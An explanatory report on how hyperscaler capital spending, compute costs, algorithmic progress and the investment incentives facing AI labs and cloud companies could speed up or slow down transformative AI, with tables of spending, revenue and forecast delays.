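# How labour markets, macroeconomic conditions and private investment speed up or slow down transformative AI

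## What is transformative AI, and what does building it cost?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the idea in a 2016 essay, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The definition specifies the size of the effect but not the kind of system that causes it. Several fairly narrow systems would therefore qualify if together they changed how most work gets done, while a single system able to do nearly any job would not qualify if it stayed unused in a laboratory.

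The arrival date therefore depends on how soon research produces capable enough systems and how soon those systems spread through firms, public services and homes. This spread, called deployment, can be slower than the research. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that adoption by large companies is "a decade-long thing", according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). On the same call he reported that Volkswagen planned to give Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to more than 330,000 employees.

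Research and deployment also compete for compute, the computing capacity available for training models, running experiments and serving users. Economic conditions can slow one without slowing the other. If investors lost confidence, for example, they might stop funding a new data centre while offices continued to adopt existing models.

### One dollar, from investor to revenue

Private money pays for most frontier AI, and investors can supply it in two ways. They can invest in a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The lab then spends much of the money renting compute. Or they can invest in a hyperscaler, a very large cloud-computing company that builds and owns data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta or Oracle. Alphabet is both, since it owns the lab Google DeepMind, so it is a convenient example for tracing where the money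 goes.

For years Alphabet could pay for its data centres out of profits. In the third quarter of 2026, its capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power supply) was 121% of the cash its operations brought in. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, in that quarter. Outside investors are therefore now helping to fund its data centres.

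Alphabet told analysts that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres, as quoted in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a running tally of the industry's spending. Much of the server money goes to chip suppliers. Nvidia and AMD dominate that market, though the hyperscalers increasingly design their own chips, such as Alphabet's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. One motive, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026), is to keep the profit margin an outside supplier would have taken.

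The chips need a building and a lot of electricity, and the industry now measures data centres by the power they draw. One gigawatt would supply about 750,000 American homes. In September 2025, S&P Global put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $25 billion to $30 billion. That is probably low for a site ordered today, because it excludes custom chips and because memory has become more expensive since. Microsoft added about a gigawatt in the second quarter of 2026, when its capital expenditure was $41 billion. That figure is only loosely comparable with S&P's estimate, because companies pay for much of a site before it opens and some of the money goes to ordinary processors for non-AI work.

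Companies that cannot build computing capacity fast enough rent it. Some of the suppliers are neoclouds, younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips and borrow heavily to buy them. Microsoft rents from two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius. Alphabet agreed in 2026 to rent chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or about $11 billion a year, as the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS reported in *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026). Alphabet's finance chief conceded that renting would reduce profit margins for a while, and described it as a stopgap until the company's own capacity caught up.

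The next step is the training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data by adjusting its internal numbers. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that chips and research staff were the two largest costs of developing models such as GPT-4 and the first Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each. Costs have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic has committed to using 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips to train its Claude models, which gives some idea of the present scale.

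The final training run of a released model apparently uses only a small part of a lab's compute. Labs do not publish how they divide their compute. The best outside estimate, from the research group Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), is that OpenAI spent around $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for serving users. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and to models that OpenAI never released. This estimate covers one lab in one year, before the large growth in paying users in 2025 and 2026, so the share that goes to serving customers may well be higher today.

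Managers can also change the split. Microsoft describes its machines as one interchangeable pool and moves capacity to whichever use looks most valuable. Alphabet gives frontier AI development priority over its main products (Search, YouTube and its cloud), according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), though this is a machine-made summary of the company's July call and so only rough evidence. A lab short of money would have a reason to shift capacity towards serving customers, since that brings in cash immediately and experiments do not.

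Finally, the company sells the trained model as a product, charging by subscription or by usage. Early on, a product can cost more to run than it earns. Meta told investors in October that its Muse AI was very compute-intensive, and that it expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show $63.9 billion of cloud revenue for July to September 2026, with its Azure computing service up 48% on the year. They also show $677 billion in contracted sales that Microsoft has not yet booked as revenue.

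Some of this revenue comes indirectly from investors in AI labs. OpenAI rents computing from Microsoft, so money invested in OpenAI becomes revenue for Microsoft. On the October earnings call, a Goldman Sachs analyst put OpenAI's share of revenue for the quarter at 11%. These sales are weaker evidence of lasting demand than sales to a carmaker or a bank, because they continue only as long as the lab can raise money or earn its own. However, Microsoft (2026) told analysts on its July earnings call that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than the frontier labs.

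Each dollar invested must bring in roughly 12 to 16 cents a year to replace what wears out, before covering electricity, staff or a return to the investor. Alphabet expects servers to last six years and data centres between seven and forty, depending on the part. Written off in equal yearly amounts, the 65 cents spent on servers loses about 11 cents a year, and the 35 cents spent on buildings loses between 1 and 5.

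### Which costs can a company cut quickly?

How far a downturn could slow AI depends partly on how much of this spending a company can stop, and how soon.

Companies can cut spending on staff quickly. Microsoft's headcount fell by 2% in the year to June 2026, partly because of a voluntary retirement programme, and it has since announced another voluntary exit offer. Over the same period, the company kept increasing its spending on computing and talent for research and development, so it evidently made the cuts elsewhere. A frontier lab could cut researchers just as quickly, but they would probably join its rivals, and rehiring them would be slow and expensive.

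Customers who rent compute by the hour can stop at any time, but large users sign contracts that commit them to paying for years. The $677 billion that customers have promised Microsoft, which covers office software as well as computing, has an average duration of 2.3 years. Microsoft expects to record only about 30% of it as revenue within twelve months.

Chips are the largest item. On the July call, an analyst asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry turned out to have overbuilt. Amy Hood, the finance chief, answered that processors have relatively short lead times, so if demand changes "you just slow down" the buying. A company can put up the shell of a data centre and decide later how many chips to install. Microsoft has been shifting its spending towards short-lived assets, mostly processors, which made up roughly three-quarters of its capital expenditure in the third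 quarter of 2026, up from half the year before, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) from the Chinese newswire 财联社.

This argument is persuasive, but only for chips not yet bought. Installed chips are already paid for and cost comparatively little to run, so their owners have good reason to keep using them. A halt in spending on new chips would therefore stop the stock of compute from growing well before it made the stock shrink.

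Hood's account also fits Microsoft better than it fits some other companies. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases not yet begun and other obligations. The $1.08 trillion total extends past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), and is more than five times Alphabet's planned capital spending this year. It covers equipment, inventory, leases and energy. Alphabet could no doubt delay or renegotiate some of these commitments, at a price, but it cannot simply slow its spending because they are already signed.

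Buildings and power supply last longest. Microsoft now assumes that its data centres will be used for 25 years, up from 15. Hood called spending on land and construction "actually quite flexible", because a builder can change when the work is done. Much of that flexibility is lost once the concrete is poured or the lease is signed. Meta, for instance, has committed to pay a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and then to lease the Louisiana site from 2029 and the Texas site from 2028. It agreed to those rents without knowing what the AI market will be like when they are due.

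### How much the hyperscalers spend

The yearly totals below come from *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, by the investment company Vanguard. Vanguard labels the 2026 figure as actual, but it is still a forecast because the year is not over.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
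| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $777 billion | +87% |

Spending has grown eightfold in six years, and growth has sped up every year since a small dip in 2023. Some of it pays for ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses and deliveries, rather than AI.

The companies' guidance for 2026 is close to the forecast. In late October, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion, for a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. By Fitzgerald's count, the four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they would have to spend more than $200 billion in the fourth quarter to meet their guidance.

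Capital expenditure totals depend on accounting as well as on how much companies build. When Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centres, many of its future leases no longer counted as capital expenditure. Microsoft lowered its 2026 figure to about $175 billion for that reason alone, without changing its plans. It later cut the figure to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late, not because it was short of money.

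So far, the companies have described their 2027 spending plans without giving dollar figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly", and Microsoft expects its own to accelerate between January and June. The available dollar figures are outside forecasts. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a trillion dollars together, and the analysts' consensus reported by Vanguard is about $1.1 trillion for the hyperscalers as a group. That consensus keeps yearly spending between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030, so analysts already expect it to level off, even without a recession.

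### Where economic conditions act on the chain

A headwind is an economic condition that slows the development or deployment of AI, and a tailwind is one that speeds it up. Each first affects one step between investment and revenue, but its effects can spread to other steps.

| Economic condition | Step on which it acts first |
|---|---|
| Fall in the stock market | Investors' funding of labs and hyperscalers |
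| Lenders pull back or charge more | Data centres built on borrowed money, neoclouds above all |
| Higher interest rates | The return every asset must earn, especially long-lived buildings and power supply |
| Rivalry between companies | The decision to buy chips ahead of revenue |
| Shortage of researchers | Experiments and training runs |
| Shortage of construction workers and electricians | Data centres and their power supply |
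| High wages or scarce workers among customers | Sales of AI products that replace or assist labour |
| Recession | Revenue, and the profits that pay for the next round of building |

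## How much does AI progress depend on spending?

The hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew eightfold between 2020 and 2026, and AI models improved greatly over the same period. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from this spending, because researchers were also finding methods that get more out of the same hardware. An investment slump would slow AI only a little if researchers would keep finding such methods without more spending, but a great deal if finding and using them takes ever more computing.

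### Splitting progress into three factors

Researchers usually measure the combined effect of spending and better methods as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that lets a lab reach the same capability with less compute. If a lab's new methods need a sixth of the compute that last year's did, the lab has six times the effective compute on the same machines.

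Physical compute depends in turn on how much the lab spends and how much computing a dollar buys. Growth therefore splits into three factors:

*growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar × algorithmic progress*

Each term is the factor by which a quantity grows in a year. Suppose that every year spending triples, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, and algorithms become six times as efficient. Effective compute then grows about 25-fold a year. The number of years needed for a thousandfold gain is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

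| Case | Spending | Computing per dollar | Algorithmic progress | Yearly growth | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 3 | 1.4 | 6 | 25.2 | 2.1 |
| Spending stays flat | 1 | 1.4 | 6 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| Spending stays flat and algorithmic progress halves | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Holding spending flat adds only about 13 months to the wait, because the other two factors keep compounding. But researchers need compute to run experiments on new methods, so a shortage of compute could also slow algorithmic progress. If the shortage halves that progress, as in the last row, the wait is more than twice as long as in the first row.

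Spending here means the yearly cost of the compute a lab uses, much like rent. Capital expenditure is different because a company that holds it flat still adds chips. Vanguard's totals give a rough idea of the difference. The hyperscalers have invested about $1.9 trillion over the past six years, which is the life Alphabet assumes for a server. If they invested $777 billion in both 2027 and 2028, the same as in 2026, the rolling six-year total would still rise by about a third in the first year and about a quarter in the second. Newer chips would also do more per dollar. Flat capital expenditure would therefore slow AI progress less than the flat spending in the table, at least for the first few years.

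### How fast is each factor growing?

The industry's spending has recently grown more slowly than threefold a year. Hyperscaler capital expenditure grew by a factor of 1.7 in 2025 and is on course to grow by a factor of 1.9 in 2026. If spending grows by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 3, a thousandfold gain takes about 2.5 years, and freezing spending adds only about nine months.

Compute for training individual models has grown faster than that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If computing per dollar improved 1.4-fold a year, spending on those training runs must have nearly tripled each year. That growth estimate is now two years old, and the analysts' consensus is that capital expenditure will level off after 2027.

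The figure of 1.4 for computing per dollar matches Moore's law, the historical pattern in which chip density doubled about every two years, or grew 32-fold in a decade. The figure is a rough guide to what AI computing costs, and the recent rise in memory prices has probably held the true figure down.

Algorithmic progress is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody observes it directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by first placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests). The paper then uses Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. Models within a Llama family share the same methods and differ mainly in size, so any difference in their capability should come from compute. Finally, the paper attributes to algorithms any gains in the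 best models beyond what their additional compute would predict.

Capability is *k* × log(compute) + *b*, where *b* stands for the quality of the methods. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 a year, or e^(0.297/0.168).

The range around that 6 is 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, because the Llama 2 family implies fourfold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 family implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, they got about ninefold progress a year.

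On their scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A thousandfold gain in effective compute corresponds to about 1.2 units, or roughly two such steps. With compute held fixed, better methods would have produced about 0.3 units a year, slightly more than half the actual gain.

### Kaplan's account of Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives methods an even larger share. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released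 in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding that number in a single run.

He also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. The two statements are consistent because a training run is only one use of compute. If each of the 500,000 Trainium chips that Anthropic has committed to using did 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (a rough guess), together they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about eight days. For the rest of the year they could serve customers, run experiments, generate synthetic training data, or do reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores.

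Spending on synthetic data complicates the estimates of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues count the compute in the final training run and attribute the remaining gains to methods. If a lab spends heavily on synthetic data and then trains a modest model on it, the improvement looks like algorithmic progress even though much of it came from the compute used to generate the data. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, for a similar reason. Part of the sixfold figure therefore probably reflects spending that the estimate omits.

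### A forecast with slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI would reach certain abilities if compute grew more slowly. It measures ability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

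Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective training compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the level of algorithms *A*:

*Y = F(A × C)*

The second describes how algorithms improve, where *E* is the compute used for experiments:

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. As algorithms improve, A^β rises and progress slows, because the easier ideas have already been found. Only more experimental compute can offset this, so in the long run algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If that compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would gradually fade.

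Whitfill and colleagues then noted that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon had both grown at roughly constant rates. They inferred that a given percentage rise in effective compute always produces the same percentage rise in the time horizon. If experiments and training also keep constant shares of compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of total research compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

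Whitfill and colleagues checked the constant return on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The line flattened slightly at the top. They did not consider this decisive, and two families are limited evidence.

The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as *The Information* reported them in September 2025, and assumes that spending growth then continues at its 2029–2030 rate. It also assumes that computing per dollar keeps improving at its rate since 2018. On this path, compute grows at about its previous pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

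| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, 50% success | About 2 years |
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them would have to happen during the slow years. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening they had seen in the data, the delay for week-long tasks rose from 2 years to 7. Adding human researchers to the model only slightly reduced the effect of halving compute growth, which then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That result depends on how easily researchers can replace compute, which economists dispute.

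In the worked example, flat spending slows growth in physical compute from 4.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year, which in logarithms is less than a quarter of the old rate. Under the proportional rule, growth in effective compute slows to the same degree. A thousandfold gain then takes about nine years, compared with 3.2 years if algorithmic progress is unaffected, and nearly all the disagreement about how much spending matters falls within that range.

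A change of method apparently sped up AI progress by itself, which is one reason to doubt that the link with spending is so tight. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Whitfill and colleagues' series for OpenAI's compute shows no matching jump.

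The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems will do enough of the research themselves to speed up progress without more compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. It also predicted that limits on compute would slow progress "somewhat" and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

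The events of 2026 cannot settle the matter, since the forecast has compute growing at about its old pace until 2028.

### Does algorithmic progress need growing compute?

An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, removed its innovations one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

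The missing gains appeared in experiments that varied the size of the models. These compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced after 2017. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, about the amount typically used to train a notable model in 2023, the trend implies a 352-fold reduction in compute. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7.

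Together, the transformer and the new rule account for 88% of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured in logarithms. Both produce larger gains for labs with more compute. Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue for years after a discovery, simply because labs keep using it to build larger models. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". Such limits would also make discoveries harder, since a method that helps only at large scale can look useless in a small test.

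This is good evidence that scale matters, but the exact percentage is not very reliable. The models had at most 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation far beyond that size. The work also covers progress only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a main source of it. The transformer already gave about a 77-fold gain at 2017 training budgets, so labs would have kept a large part of its benefit even if budgets had stopped growing then.

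The gains from better data seem to depend less on scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each combination of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. With training compute fixed at 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model design gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 1.9-fold a year.

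Patel and Han think model design did matter, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, for example by stopping long training runs from breaking down. An experiment at a small fixed scale would miss most of that benefit. Careful data filtering, by contrast, may help large models less than small ones, because large models can tolerate lower-quality data.

The lowest estimates of algorithmic progress come from the studies that measured it at small scale or corrected for scale:

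| Study | What it measured | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Overall capability of leading models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5-fold (range 2 to 37) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, scaled up to the usual budgets of notable models | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Public data and methods, 2019–2025, at a small fixed budget | 1.9-fold |

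The comparison is rough because the studies cover different years and only the first two include reinforcement learning. Even so, 6 seems high as an estimate of what a lab would achieve with a fixed amount of compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme version of the dependence on scale. The usual model makes capability the product of algorithms *A* and training compute *T*. The alternative is:

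*capability = min(A, T) × T*

If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* alone leaves it at 100, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling both raises it to 400. If capability really worked this way, a lab with a fixed amount of compute would soon gain nothing from further research.

But the same paper offers another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If they expected it to stay flat, they would have good reason to look for methods that work well at the scale they had. In that case, a freeze in compute would slow progress less than the historical record suggests. Nobody can check this directly, because compute has grown throughout the field's modern history.

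In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the distortion is small when labs measure progress over short periods. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a lab trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the new methods appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. If the lab used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the advantage might be 2.5-fold, a quarter lower.

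Reducing the sixfold figure by a quarter gives 4.5, which lengthens the wait for a thousandfold gain under flat spending from 3.2 years to about 3.8. This is a fair point about measurement, but it doesn't address the harder problem of discovery, because the researchers who found the 2026 methods had 2026 compute for their experiments. Davidson asks AI companies to publish measurements that could replace his invented numbers.

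### Does spending still set the pace?

The best evidence that spending matters less than it did comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was larger than its predecessors and had a clearly better pretraining loss than the later o3, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 scored 137, according to 机器之心. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from OpenAI's figures that nearly all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

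A slump that only stopped labs from training ever-larger models would therefore slow AI progress less than it once would have. But reinforcement learning also needs compute, and OpenAI kept spending heavily in those years, including an estimated $5 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence that labs can spend money in the wrong place than that spending no longer matters.

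Pretraining progress then picked up again in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since February than it did from 2022 to 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and trained several larger models in quick succession. If so, ideas and compute both contributed, and the ideas had their full effect only once OpenAI could use them at scale. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim it is certain, and it fits the dates. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable speed-up in OpenAI's overall capabilities, so the sevenfold figure greatly overstates how much faster AI was improving.

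The evidence is consistent with AI progress depending moderately on spending, and more so the longer spending stays flat. In the first year or two of a freeze, labs would still have untried ideas and existing machines, and could move compute from less promising projects to better ones. Under those conditions, a thousandfold gain seems more likely to take between 3.2 and 4.8 years than nine years. If the freeze lasted much longer, labs would start to run out of ideas they could test on the compute they had, and the pessimistic model would become more realistic.

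AI systems that do research could raise or lower this estimate. They might find better methods without more compute, or they might produce so many ideas that the compute to test them became even scarcer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI had already sped up research at one lab. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what the evidence meant.

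## Why do companies keep spending before the returns are clear?

If AI progress depends even moderately on spending, its pace depends on how willing companies are to keep spending. They are buying chips and signing leases without knowing how much AI will earn. Some economists argue that this uncertainty is a reason to wait, while others argue that a company that waits may lose the market to its rivals.

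### When is it better to wait?

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the case for waiting in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They consider a company that can choose when to invest but cannot recover its money afterwards. Such a company holds something like a financial option, the right but not the obligation to invest later. It gives up this option when it invests, so the project's expected return has to cover the value of the option as well as the cost of the project.

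Suppose a data centre costs 100 and has an even chance of being worth 260 or nothing, depending on how demand for AI turns out. Investing now is worth 30 on average:

*0.5 × 260 − 100 = 30*

If the company will learn the outcome in a year, it can wait and build only if the news is good. Half the time it then gains 160, and half the time it loses nothing. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth about 73 today:

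*0.5 × (260 − 100) / 1.1 = 72.7*

The company should therefore hold off, even though investing now would be profitable on average.

This assumes the full 260 will still be available in a year. If rivals move first and a late entrant gets only a share *s* of it, waiting is worth 0.5 × (260*s* − 100) / 1.1.

| Share a late entrant keeps | Value of waiting | Value of investing now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73 | 30 |
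| 80% | 49 | 30 |
| 64% | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 14 | 30 |
| 38% | 0 | 30 |

Below about 64%, the company does better to invest at once and accept an even chance of losing everything.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed how strong the motive to keep a rival out can be in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and that it and a rival would earn 35 each if the rival entered. The monopolist would lose 65 a year from entry while the rival would gain only 35, so the monopolist would outbid the rival for the new technology needed to enter, even if it had no plans to use it.

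Twenty years earlier, Kenneth Arrow had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). If a new product would earn 120 a year and replace one that earns 100, the monopolist gains only 20 by introducing it, while a newcomer gains the full 120. Economists call this the replacement effect. The conclusions differ because Arrow assumed that a monopolist who did nothing would keep its 100, while Gilbert and Newbery assumed it would lose most of that to a rival.

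Google has arguably been in both positions. Its researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and it had built chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it didn't release one to the general public until 2023. A program that answers questions directly could take business from search advertising, so Google had little reason to hurry until a competitor released one. Worries about errors and reputation also held the company back, so the replacement effect is probably only part of the explanation.

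Pre-emption justifies today's spending only if moving early secures a large share of the market. In the example, an early investor needs 77% of the prize to break even. If two companies both invest now and split the prize equally, each spends 100 and gets back 65 on average. The prize would have to be worth 400, rather than 260, for both to break even. No hyperscaler's spending has visibly deterred the others, so the companies must expect either a far larger market or much better odds than the example assumes.

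But the example makes waiting look too attractive, because the company learns the outcome for free. In practice, somebody has to train the larger model to find out whether it works, and build the capacity to find out whether customers will pay. Construction also takes time, so a company that waits a year for good news and then takes two years to build will start selling in three years. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange found in *Investment Lags* (1996) that such delays weaken the case for waiting and can reverse it.

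### What have executives said?

Most executives describe the spending as a way to move before rivals do. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a September 2025 podcast interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that he saw more risk in building too slowly.

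Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Three months later he wrote that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that having too little would do it more harm. These views are compatible, since an industry can build too much while each company in it has good reason to build. But Altman was defending his own company's budget, so his remarks are better evidence of why OpenAI spends than of what the spending is likely to return.

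Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said more about the danger of buying too much. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined buying enough compute for $1 trillion of yearly revenue. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

Anthropic's prospectus for its November share sale nevertheless contains a strong pre-emption argument. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. An amended version added that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If AI does speed up research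 this much, a lab that starts a year late may keep well under 64% of the prize.

Apple is the clearest example of a large company that waited. It has spent far less than the hyperscalers on data centres, and in January 2026 it announced that its next models would be based on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had earlier reported a price of about $1 billion a year. If renting a rival's model remains that cheap, being late does much less harm than Zuckerberg fears, at least to a company that mainly sells something other than AI.

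### What do OpenAI and Anthropic earn?

The latest results for the two largest independent labs look very different. OpenAI's figures come from press reports collected by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic's come from its prospectus, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
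|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | 19% | −150% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without the adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The *Financial Times* put OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The companies' revenue figures are also not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some.

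OpenAI's losses are growing more slowly than its sales. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, a loss of about $1.60 for every dollar of sales. By the third quarter of 2026, the adjusted loss was $1.09 per dollar. The company still needs a lot of outside money. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts its cash use at $45 billion in 2026, well above forecasts, and another $40 billion in 2027.

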